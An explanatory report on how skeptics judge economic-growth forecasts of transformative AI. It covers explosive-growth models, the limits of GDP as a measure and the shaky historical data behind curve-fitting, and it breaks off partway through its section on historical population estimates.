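# How skeptics evaluate economic-growth models of transformative AI, and what evidence would persuade them

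## What the growth models claim and who doubts them

Growth models are systems of equations that link an economy's output to its workers, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology. Economists built most of them to explain why income per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. More recently, some economists and AI researchers have used the same equations to model an economy in which machines can do most or all of the work that people now do. AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did is usually called transformative AI.

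Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several of them into comparable scenarios. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner is at the high end, with growth of 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is at the low end, with estimates that come to about 0.12% a year of extra output.

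Explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP, the world's total annual output, adjusted for inflation) grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson (2021) used that threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tightened it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war halved world output and a recovery then added 40% in a year, the recovery would meet Davidson's threshold but not the stricter one, because output would still be only 70% of its old peak.

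At 2% annual growth, output doubles in 35 years. At 3% it doubles in 23 years, and at 30% in about 2.6. Over 25 years, 30% growth would multiply output about 700 times, so how long the growth is supposed to last matters a good deal. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires one year. Davidson's probability estimate is for output per person growing faster than 30% a year for more than ten years, which implies at least a fourteenfold rise.

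### The loop that broke

The case for explosive growth starts from history. By Davidson's figures, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. (The early figures are rough estimates.)

One explanation is a feedback loop. New ideas raise output, and where food is scarce, extra output lets more people survive, some of whom invent things. The loop speeds up because any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a worker or a machine. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output without any new inventions, since the new factories can use the old designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles. If every input also grows when output grows, each turn of the loop adds proportionally more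 than the last, so the growth rate rises.

The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose (the demographic transition). From then on, extra output made people richer but no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady 2% a year. Davidson gives about 75% to the theory that even this steady rate has depended on an ever larger number of researchers, because new ideas get harder to find. Since population growth is now slowing, he expects economic growth to slow too without very capable AI.

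If machines could do any job a person does for less money, more output could again lead to more labor. A country would invest part of its income in more machines, which would produce more goods and do more research. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, describes labor as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy. Without that limit, growth should accelerate again.

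That inference depends on its account of the past being right. Davidson concedes that most papers on very long-run growth favor a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution over a smooth acceleration across millennia. If they are right, the loop that AI would restore was never the main cause of accelerating growth. Davidson answers that a world that has seen one or two sudden jumps in growth could see another. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than the one the loop supports.

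### Three kinds of model

Curve-fitting models use the history of output and nothing else. The modeler writes the growth rate $g$ as a function of total output $Y$,

$$g = cY^{B},$$

and picks the $c$ and $B$ that best match the record. $B$ is the growth exponent. At zero, the percentage rate never changes; above zero, growth is superexponential, meaning that the rate rises as the economy gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Davidson finds that the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time world output doubled, which puts $B$ near 0.5. Carry that rule forward from 3% and growth passes 30% after seven more doublings. The first takes 23 years, the seventh under three and a half, and the whole climb about 75. (David Roodman's more elaborate fitted curve gets there sooner, with a median date of 2043.) Neither AI nor population appears anywhere in the equation,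 so the extrapolation quietly assumes that whatever drove the past acceleration is still running, including a response of population to output that ended in the nineteenth century.

In idea-based models, people work both as producers of goods and as researchers who improve technology, and the modeler lets machines take over one role or both. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review these models and find that automating production alone is enough to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. In the simplest version, output is $AK$, where $K$ is the stock of machines and $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Automating research alone has less certain effects. Automating production can still raise growth dramatically when a natural resource is scarce. In one of their examples, landowners keep 5% of all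 income, the capital share (the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital) rises from 33% to 95%, and long-run growth increases more than tenfold. The models assume that machines do replace people.

Task-based models work out whether that premise holds. They divide production into many tasks, some of which are hard to automate. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to assemble the sandwich, the person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made. In the best-known model of this type, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating one batch of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Keeping growth high requires continual further automation, and if some essential tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls back. Supporters and skeptics both use this framework. Erdil and Besiroglu use it to argue that even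 incomplete automation could raise output a hundredfold. Whether that growth would be explosive depends on how long it takes. Spread over ten years, it is 58% a year, while over forty years it is 12%, which is fast by any historical standard but not explosive.

### The main statements of the case

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It contains two different probabilities, which causes some confusion. The main text gives explosive growth by 2100 a chance of more than 10%, from a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and more than one in three that explosive growth follows. An appendix multiplies out his best guesses:

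- 45% that by 2080 there is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely;
- 80% that AI of this kind tends to produce explosive growth, going by the models;
- 75% that no unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way.

The product is 27%. Davidson adds a small allowance for explosive growth without AI and rounds to about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this 30% as though it assumed advanced AI, but his figure under that assumption is about 60%.

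Davidson does not claim much precision. He writes that on a different day he might have put the 30% at 15% or 60%. In the same appendix, he gives a larger probability, about 40%, to growth per person falling to the bottom of its recent range or below. The last of his three factors, the 75%, deserves the most suspicion, because he says he did very little research on bottlenecks, which skeptical economists talk about most. Replacing it with 25% lowers the total to about 10%. The 45% rests on surveys and forecasts from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so anyone using the calculation today should update it first.

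Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research group Epoch AI with some support from Open Philanthropy, offer three arguments. The first two are the restored loop and the hundredfold burst of automation. The third requires no new ideas, only cheap AI workers. Their best guess is that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which at 2023 hardware prices makes an AI worker cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output would then pass 30% growth by building more of them. At ten times as many operations, the higher end of the same estimate, their formula would require the economy to invest everything it produces to reach that growth rate. They accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper (prices had been halving about every two and a half years). The calculation also leaves out robot bodies.

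They raise a subtler problem with it themselves. When the human population doubles, so does the number of consumers. AI workers would add output without adding consumers, so the same number of people would all have to become vastly richer, which may be harder to achieve without better technology. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of today's richest residents would already multiply output many times over and requires no inventions.

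The review then considers nine objections, from regulation to the laws of physics, and rates five of them unlikely and four very unlikely to block explosive growth. But if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of blocking it, growth would get past all nine only 39% of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the probability higher than that. They judge explosive growth "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider any estimate under 20%, on the same condition, unreasonably low.

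Elsewhere in the review, and in Epoch AI's summary, the even odds are that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. Those two statements agree only if AI of that kind is close to certain by 2100. The review doesn't argue for this and refers readers to other work. It does warn against high confidence, because the forecast applies the models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The summary adds that growth economists had done little work on the question.

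### Who doubts the forecasts

In this report, a skeptic is anyone who doubts that AI will raise economic growth far above its historical range, regardless of how capable they expect AI to become. Skeptics have quite different reasons for this doubt.

Some skeptics doubt that AI will be capable enough to transform growth. Acemoglu's estimate has much the same implication. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports it as less than 0.1 percentage points a year of extra growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that measured labor and capital do not account for) over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Both figures are for a decade in which AI takes over a limited part of the work, so they don't apply to an economy where machines can do all of it. This dispute is mostly about what engineers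 can build and by when, so new AI systems can settle it without growth theory.

Others accept the assumptions about AI's capabilities but still expect the economy to respond slowly. The clearest example is Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he supposes that machines can perform every task a human can and calls faster growth "distinctly possible", but he expects weak links to delay it. These are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. In simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes explode, but not until about 2060. They label their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk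 past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to their beliefs about these bottlenecks.

The word "skeptic" doesn't quite fit Jones. Bayesian Investor, who expects at least 30% growth by 2040, notes in the blog reply *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that Jones's fastest scenario has growth at 13% by that year. At that rate an economy doubles in under six years, which most people outside this debate would call an explosion.

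Other skeptics distrust the models whether they predict faster growth or rule it out. They have a good argument, because standard growth models struggle to explain even the steady 2%. Davidson notes that most models that try to explain where technology comes from give constant growth only if some parameter takes one exact value. If the value is slightly different, growth either keeps accelerating or dies out. Models with that defect are a poor guide to an economy unlike any on record. Trammell and Korinek set out the conditions under which growth would accelerate but decline to say how likely those conditions are. Davidson accepts that distrust of the models is reasonable but argues that it also undermines confident dismissal of faster growth, because growth has risen enormously before, and if nobody knows why, another rise can't be ruled out. This argument works against someone who puts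 the probability of such a rise at 0.1%, or against the economists in the survey he cites, who were at least 90% sure that average growth would stay below 5%. It doesn't support a probability of 30% or 50%.

### The questions to ask, in order

All of these kinds of skeptics can ask the same questions about a new forecast. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

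1. What exactly does it predict? World output or output per person, for one year or for ten, and would official statistics register it?
2. From what data? A forecast that relies on 150 years of national accounts has a different footing from one that needs estimates for 5000 BCE.
3. How well does the model fit those data, above all in the years since 1900, when the old loop had stopped working?
4. Which assumptions produce the result? The way to find out is to change them one at a time, as with Davidson's 75%.
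5. What would show it to be wrong, and how soon? A forecast for 2100 ought to imply something about the 2030s as well.

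## Whether GDP can measure the growth being forecast

Statisticians estimate economic growth from the prices and sales of thousands of products, from haircuts to cloud storage. They work out how much the quantity of each has changed and average the changes into one growth rate. The averaging method makes little difference when output of most products grows at a similar pace. In an economy where machines do most of the work, output of some products might double every year while output of others barely grows. The official growth rate could then be 3% or 30%, depending on the method.

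### How statisticians compute real growth

Real GDP growth is the average growth of the quantities of all goods, each weighted by its current share of spending:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth of good $i$'s quantity and $\sigma_i$ is its share of spending, so a 1% rise in the quantity of a good that takes 20% of spending adds 0.2% to the total. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review of growth models with Korinek, starts from this formula in his essay *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026).

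Suppose people in an economy spend 90% of their money on bread and 10% on computers. Each year, bread output grows 2% and computer output grows 30%. In the first year, the economy grows by 0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 30%, which is 4.8%. If computers get cheaper as their output grows, so that people keep spending 10% of their money on them, the economy grows 4.8% every year. Statisticians link the years in a chain by multiplying their growth factors (1.048 for each year), so economists call the result chain-weighted GDP. After 30 years, it has risen about fourfold.

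Valuing the same 30 years of output at first-year prices throughout makes measured output rise about 260-fold, because there are more than 2,600 times as many computers by the end and each is still valued at its original price. Chain-weighting is meant to prevent this sort of result, in which growth in the final year is almost 30%, close to the threshold for explosive growth, even though people still spend nine-tenths of their money on bread.

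Each link still requires a choice of which year's prices to use. The two-good economy grows 4.8% at last year's prices but only 4.2% at this year's, because computers have become cheaper and so count for less. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis takes the geometric mean of the two (a Fisher index), which here is 4.5%. The gap between the two rates is small in this example, but it widens quickly when a price collapses, as AI prices have.

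A product that AI makes almost free does not raise GDP growth for long unless people buy enough more of it to keep their spending on it as high as before. Otherwise, its weight in GDP shrinks, and measured growth comes to depend on the products that are still expensive.

### Errors that better statistics could fix

Statistical agencies can also apply a sound formula to bad data. A free product has a price of zero, so it gets no weight in household spending however much people use it. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite figures for May 2025 of about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers and 400 million weekly users, so more than nine in ten users paid nothing. Agencies can also miss improvements in quality. They often measure health care by what it costs, so a program that catches more tumors for the same money adds nothing to measured output. GDP counts restaurant meals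 but not meals that families cook at home, so it would also leave out a household robot's cooking.

Some improvements even reduce measured GDP. If a chatbot correctly tells patients that they don't need an appointment, the patients are no worse off, but GDP includes fewer appointments.

Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to record which AI services firms buy, which tasks workers do with which tools, and how long things take, but they don't offer a replacement for GDP. They also suggest using electricity output, which is already easy to measure, as a rough indicator of AI use. They support the call for more detail with a historical example. Input-output tables from the age of steam, had anyone kept them, would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the arrival of the factory system. To see that, an economist would have needed a count of factories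 and of textile workers in towns.

GDP-B (the B is for benefits) is a method for estimating the value people get from free products, described in *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025). Researchers offer people money to give up a product for a month, and they carry out the offer for a few participants chosen at random, which gives everyone a reason to answer honestly. In surveys from 2016 and 2017, the median American user wanted about $38 a month to give up Facebook. The researchers then add the product's value to people's ordinary income and recompute growth. Counting Facebook alone raises estimated US growth between 2003 and 2017 by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

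That small figure covers only one product, Facebook. Brynjolfsson's newer surveys put the combined value of 24 categories of digital products at about $900 a month per person beyond what people pay for them, or 18% of average income. If all of that benefit had appeared within 20 years, official statistics would have missed about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. The total is probably too high because it doesn't account for substitution between categories (someone who loses social media can still read the news). It also relies on people's own valuations of products they may wish they used less. One study that Brynjolfsson cites attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

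For ChatGPT, the median answer was $25 a month, about the same as for bananas or museum visits. Brynjolfsson calls these results very preliminary. If each of roughly 340 million Americans got that much value from ChatGPT, the total would be about $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy. The median doesn't reflect how much more heavy users value it, so the true total could be several times larger, but it would still be small relative to the economy.

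Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, returned to the subject from the production side in a staff paper that the Bank of Canada published in June 2026. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) converts the electricity that US data centers use for AI into hours of chip use, then multiplies the hours by what chips rent for. This gives $37 billion of spending in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025. The paper then adjusts for quality. The lowest price for a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 97% a year per unit of text, which the paper reduces to 94% because models also give longer answers than they used to. At that rate, a dollar buys about 16 times as much each year. The paper makes a smaller adjustment for training, where the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds a year.

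They then imagine the AI industry as an island that imports electricity and labor and exports answers. The island's "AI GDP" is what it produces minus what it imports. In 2025 this was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. The industry's growth rate depends greatly on the measure used.

| Measure of the US AI industry | Growth from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs | 5-fold |
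| Spending on computing | 6-fold |
| Computing capacity | 10-fold |
| Quality-adjusted output | about 570-fold |
| Real "AI GDP" | about 740-fold |

Korinek and McKelvey multiply the 2023 figure by the last row to get a real AI GDP for 2025 of $31 trillion in 2023 dollars. That is about the size of the whole US economy, but the industry's output was worth only $250 billion at 2025 prices. This is the computers-and-bread problem in real data, so the $31 trillion shouldn't be read as the size of the industry.

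Hardly any of this shows in headline GDP growth. Firms buy most AI services as inputs to other products, and national accounts subtract such purchases to avoid double counting. Prices also fall nearly as fast as quality-adjusted output rises, so the industry's share of spending stays small. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that every quality improvement passes straight through into final goods. Under that assumption, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

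A rough calculation for 2024 shows how much that bound depends on the choice of index. AI GDP was about 0.15% of the US economy in 2023 and then grew 2,600%. This adds nearly 4 points to national growth at 2023 prices, but only about a third of a point at 2024 prices. The geometric mean of the two indexes gives about 2 points.

Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that the full boost took place, since better benchmark scores may be worth little to someone who uses a powerful model to write a short email. They also accept that measurement errors are too small today to change the headline figures much. They propose a satellite account, a separate set of tables that an agency publishes alongside GDP, so that the industry is visible before it becomes large. They worry about what comes later. Better chips and free websites were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited how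 much growth could go unrecorded. AI might remove that limit by replacing the people. Its prices might then fall more slowly, because customers would compare them with the cost of a worker instead of the price of last year's model, and growth in capacity could suddenly show up in GDP.

### When tastes change with income

Trammell argues that even if the agencies fixed all of these errors, real GDP could still grow faster when people's lives improve less, because there is no consistent quantity for the agencies to measure.

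GDP works well as a measure of prosperity under two conditions. Everyone must have the same tastes, and a richer person must buy the same mix of goods as a poorer one, only more of each. Economists call the second condition homothetic preferences. If both hold, one can rank every basket of goods by a number $U$ that doubles when every quantity in the basket doubles. Shoppers adjust their purchases until relative prices match the extra satisfaction that another unit of each good would bring, written $U_i$. The spending share of good $i$, of which people buy the quantity $x_i$, is then $U_i x_i / U$, and the growth formula becomes

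$$\sum_i \sigma_i g_i = \sum_i \frac{U_i x_i}{U}\, g_i = \frac{1}{U}\frac{dU}{dt}.$$

Measured growth equals the growth of $U$. Higher GDP always means a better basket, and the order in which goods improve makes no difference.

Real consumers violate the second condition, so the proof fails for them. The mix of goods they buy changes with their income. For example, food makes up almost all of a starving person's spending but almost none of a billionaire's.

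Trammell's main example has two goods, food and string quartets. At first there is only food, and its quantity grows 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet. The number of performances grows 1% a year, while food keeps growing at 5%. People have everything they would have had otherwise, plus music. Yet measured growth is now a weighted average of 5% and 1% that falls over time to 1%.

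The fall comes from satiation. In the example, the satisfaction from each good approaches a ceiling:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{(c+\bar{c})^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta > 1$$

Here $c$ is the quantity consumed, $\bar{u}$ is the ceiling, $\bar{c}$ is a constant that sets satisfaction to zero when none of the good is consumed, and $\theta$ sets how quickly people tire of more. When quantities are large, spending on a good is proportional to $c^{1-\theta}$. With $\theta = 2$ it is proportional to $1/c$, so the faster the quantity of a good grows, the faster spending on it falls relative to spending on other goods. Spending on quartets therefore rises by about 4% a year relative to spending on food. If quartets start with a tenth of all spending, measured growth is 4.6%. After 57 years they account for half of spending and growth is 3%. After another 57 they account for nine-tenths and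 growth is 1.4%.

If the quartets in the example later disband, everyone eats exactly the same food as if quartets had never been invented. But real GDP is lower than it would have been, because the chain still includes all the years of slow growth, and the loss of the music lowered it further. Two economies with identical goods and identical people can therefore have different real GDPs because of what they used to consume. For this reason, Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, called GDP "a bizarrely constructed object". He also said on an Epoch AI podcast that "real GDP is not a quantity".

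GDP-B, which adds the value people get from a new good above its price, would not help. In the 2025 version of the argument, the new good is so expensive when it arrives that nobody buys it, so there is no missing value to add, and growth still falls later.

Trammell agrees that GDP works for the comparisons people usually make. Richer countries are nearly always better places to live than poor ones, and later centuries better than earlier ones. Both statements would remain true in the world of the string quartets. But the example shows that GDP can be unreliable for comparing two possible futures, which is what forecasts of transformative AI do. He writes that if someone telephoned from 2046 to say which of two futures had come about, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

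The examples prove that this can happen, but they don't support his claim that it happens "often". That claim would require assigning probabilities to the possible paths of technology, which he declines to do.

### How far the argument carries

The result depends heavily on the ceiling on satisfaction. If $\theta$ is below 1, people never tire of food quickly enough for its share of spending to shrink. Spending drifts back toward food, and growth climbs back toward 5%. Jess Riedel raised a version of this objection in the discussion under Trammell's 2025 post. He expects rapid technical progress to show up as rapid GDP growth as long as some people have wants with no natural limit, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy.

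For GDP growth to stay modest, output of the new good must also keep growing slowly. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by spending, so it can't be lower than the slowest of them. If machines raise the output of everything people buy by at least 30% a year, measured growth is at least 30%, whatever people's tastes. A fully automated economy with modest GDP growth must therefore devote most of its spending to goods whose output machines can't increase quickly. Suppose output of some goods doubles every year and output of the rest grows 2%. To keep GDP growth under 30%, the slow-growing goods must account for more than 71% of all spending. To keep it under 10%, they must account for about 92%.

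What would people spend 92% of their money on? Trammell suggests natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, parts of government and the human touch. These are in fixed or nearly fixed supply, and he gives about one chance in three that something of the sort keeps growth from ever exceeding ten times today's rate. (He points out that banning the rental of beaches would help GDP to explode again, and would make people worse off.)

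His more original suggestion is that which goods are slow can change over time. In one of his models, every good eventually becomes free, each on its own date, and its output grows ever faster as that date approaches. People always spend their whole budget on goods that are close to becoming free but aren't yet. Digital books are a bit like this, since anyone can have unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* and readers spend their money on new novels. Measured growth in the model stays at 400% a year even though the output of every good explodes. The 400% figure depends on the unit of time he chose.

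Newer goods might grow more slowly because researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and because manufacturers learn by making things and have had less practice with the new ones. Neither reason has to hold for AI. New products such as computer chips have often grown much faster than old ones, and Trammell offers the whole mechanism only as a "tentative guess" about why growth in the leading economies has been so steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) gives that guess some theoretical support. In its model, firms introduce a constant number of new goods per year, each with an ordinary product life cycle. Official statistics then record steady positive growth although the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not increase exponentially, so measured growth can overstate an economy's progress as well as understate it.

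Riedel also complains that this is an old idea, Baumol's cost disease, in which goods whose production improves slowly take up a rising share of spending. Trammell mostly accepts that, but replies that the usual form of the cost disease requires a task only humans can do, while his version applies even under full automation. Riedel thinks the past should be a decent guide to how tastes respond to abundance. Trammell answers that at 30% growth the economy would soon be thousands of times larger, and nobody has any evidence about what people that rich would want. I think Trammell has the stronger argument here, but unknown tastes could raise measured growth just as easily as lower it.

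Trammell himself puts limited weight on the argument. In the 2025 post he wrote that it isn't "a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth". His example there has one good that people soon have enough of and a new one that they never tire of. Once automation arrives, productivity in both grows 30% a year for 14 years. Growth in the new good then stalls, and measured growth drops to 1.5% even though output of the old good doubles every year. By then the economy has met Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth for more than ten years. In the 2026 essay, Trammell gives even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate, which puts his median forecast right at that threshold.

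### Whether to settle the measure before forecasting

A forecaster arguably has to deal with all this first. A claim that AI will transform the world is about what people will be able to make and do, and GDP growth of 30% is neither necessary nor sufficient for that transformation. Many readers use growth forecasts to judge something else, such as how far AI might upset the balance of power between countries or endanger humanity. Trammell says that this was a main motive of some of the people who asked for his views on growth, and that he now thinks growth is less closely linked to these risks than he used to think. A skeptic could win a bet on 3% growth and be right about little else, because GDP could grow that slowly even in a world with robot factories and cures for most diseases.

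Erdil and Besiroglu instead forecast what statistical agencies would report, whatever it means. The great advantage is that anyone can check the forecast against a government table, even people who disagree about prosperity. Forecasters also don't have to wait for a perfect index, which economists will never agree on. The reported figure has some meaning as well. Trammell tentatively grants that GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending roughly follows their attention.

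Reported GDP growth depends on accounting rules, and the rules change. The 2008 international standard began to treat research and development as investment, and the 2025 edition counts data as an asset. Extreme growth would also make the figures more sensitive to which year's prices are used. In the 2024 calculation above, the same AI industry added nearly 4 percentage points to national growth at one year's prices and a third of a point at another's. If whole sectors behaved like that, the choice of prices, which today matters only to specialists, could determine whether reported growth passed 30%.

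It is better to name the index and add some quantities that don't depend on prices. John Wentworth, in an essay that a reader quoted under Trammell's 2025 post, prefers to keep old prices because they show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell persuasively replies that if someone invented very cheap caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at last year's prices would rise enormously without the world looking especially odd. Physical measures avoid this problem. Riedel recommends energy use, and the annual output of robots or computing capacity would also work.

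These alternatives to GDP also have faults. Between 2023 and 2025, electricity costs in the US AI industry rose half as much as its computing capacity, because chips became more efficient. A country can also raise its energy use by wasting energy. Energy use is a good measure of the scale of activity but a poor measure of how well people live. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure well-being from how much money people will accept for a small extra risk of death, since that reveals how much they value the rest of their lives. By this method, Americans' lifetime well-being has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while standard calculations from consumption show roughly a doubling. But the index is too sensitive to the interest rate to settle a bet, because if the right rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one Trammell and Jones used, well-being has fallen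 by more than half.

A usable forecast might therefore be that US real GDP, calculated by the Bureau of Economic Analysis's present method and as published two years afterward, will grow 30% in some year before 2045, and that electricity generation and robot production will each grow at least 20% in the same year. This forecast can be judged without a theory of prosperity. If all three happen, it was right. If none does, it was wrong, and problems with measuring GDP can't excuse it. If electricity generation and robot production grow that fast but GDP doesn't, the forecaster was wrong about GDP and should say so, but Trammell's argument becomes a serious candidate for the reason.

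### Putting a limit on unmeasured growth

Economists have suggested before that growth happened but the statistics missed it. US output per hour of work grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year over the following decade, just as smartphones and social media spread. Several economists suggested that mismeasurement explained part of the slowdown. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016; journal version 2017) tested this idea by calculating how much output would have to be missing from the statistics. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, annual output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per American.

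He then looked for evidence of the missing output. The slowdown had occurred in 29 of 30 advanced economies with suitable data, and it was no worse in countries that made or used more digital technology. Most estimates of the value people got from the internet beyond what they paid were less than a twentieth of the missing output. The largest, which valued leisure time at the average wage, was $842 billion, less than a third. To account for all the missing output, the digital industries' unrecorded growth would have had to be five times their recorded growth over the period.

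Syverson also compared output with income. The two should be equal, so if firms were paying workers to make products and then giving those products away, recorded income should exceed recorded output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was still growing fast, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages. Syverson regards no single test as decisive, but together they make it very hard to believe that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown.

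The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose that official US output is $30 trillion and someone claims that true growth has been ten points a year higher than reported for the past five years. Ten points compounded over five years is 61%, so the statistics would be hiding about $18 trillion of annual output:

$$\$30\text{ trillion} \times (1.10^5 - 1) \approx \$18\text{ trillion}$$

If GDP missed ten percentage points of growth a year for five years, it would end up omitting about $54,000 of annual output per resident. Brynjolfsson's survey total for all digital products, which took decades to develop, is $10,800 a year per person, and even that is probably too high. Missing one point a year for five years would omit $1.5 trillion, or $4,500 per resident, which is believable for a technology that people use for hours a day. Poor measurement could therefore plausibly hide one point of growth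 a year, but not ten.

Even the upper bound from Korinek and McKelvey looks high by this test. Two percentage points in 2024 and four in 2025 add up to about 6% of output, or $5,400 per resident in a $30 trillion economy, while the median person in the surveys valued a year of ChatGPT at $300. The surveys don't cover benefits to businesses, but much of that gain should appear in sales or profits, which statistical agencies record.

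Korinek and McKelvey would object that past cases are a poor guide to a technology that replaces workers, and they may be right about the size of future errors. But somebody would still have to receive the $18 trillion. The larger the claimed amount, the easier it should be to find households with far more goods, firms with far higher profits, or factories with far higher electricity bills.

This test does not refute Trammell's argument, because on his account the statistics are complete and correctly give a low weighted average. A supporter who relies on his argument has to accept that the GDP forecast was wrong, and the rest of the forecast then has to be judged by any other quantities the supporter named beforehand.

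## Checking the historical data

Economists began to measure national output systematically only in the twentieth century. For earlier dates, they multiply estimated population by estimated output per person. The usual figures for 10,000 BCE are 4 million people and $400 a year each, which makes world output $1.6 billion. Curve-fitting forecasts treat that estimate as an observation, just like the $73.6 trillion figure for 2019.

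### How the series are built

For *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) compiled his own series. He takes population from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income per person from Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates. Maddison gives world averages for only three dates before 1600, which are $467 for the year 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400. Between these dates, he assumes income moves with population. He admits that this can go wrong. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

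Maddison's estimates put income per person in Roman Italy between that of today's Malawi and Madagascar. The Asterisk article *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* reasonably asks who was collecting the data. But income per person has little effect on estimates of ancient output growth. In Roodman's series, it rises by 17% between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, while population rises more than fortyfold. Ancient output series therefore mostly reflect population, and nearly all of them take their population figures from the same atlas.

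What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, shows how these estimates borrow from one another. The economist Michael Kremer, who argued in 1993 that larger populations produce faster growth, used the atlas back to 10,000 BCE and a 1960 magazine article for earlier dates. Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps in his own data and relied on it heavily for dates before 1500. The economic historian Bradford DeLong combined Kremer's population figures with his own income estimates to extend world output back a million years, which few others have attempted (DeLong 1998). Hanson (2000), which models history as a sequence of growth eras, then used DeLong's output estimates. A forecaster who cites all four for the year 1000 CE is therefore relying mostly on the atlas.

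Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this is because authors copied or adjusted one another's figures. The agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the totals are accurate.

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common in the nineteenth. A few places have good earlier records. Historians have used births and deaths to estimate England's population from the 1841 census back to 1541, and wage and price records, some of them from work on Chartres Cathedral, give good coverage of French incomes from 1280. HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, gives the error in world population as 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. It gives no probability that the true figures lie within these ranges, and an error of 100% would include a population of zero. Regional estimates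 can be more uncertain. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, reports that serious estimates for the Roman Empire under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

Reasonable records exist for most of the world since about 1900 and for parts of Europe since the sixteenth century, but nearly everything before 1500 is guesswork.

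### Fitting guesses to a curve

The Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane closely examined McEvedy and Jones's population atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He is most critical of economists who treat its country figures as data, since McEvedy and Jones were open about what they were doing. They wrote that there was almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to base a calculation on for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both. For Burma, they had a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their estimates start in 400 BCE. They set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. In more than a third of their countries, the population grows by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

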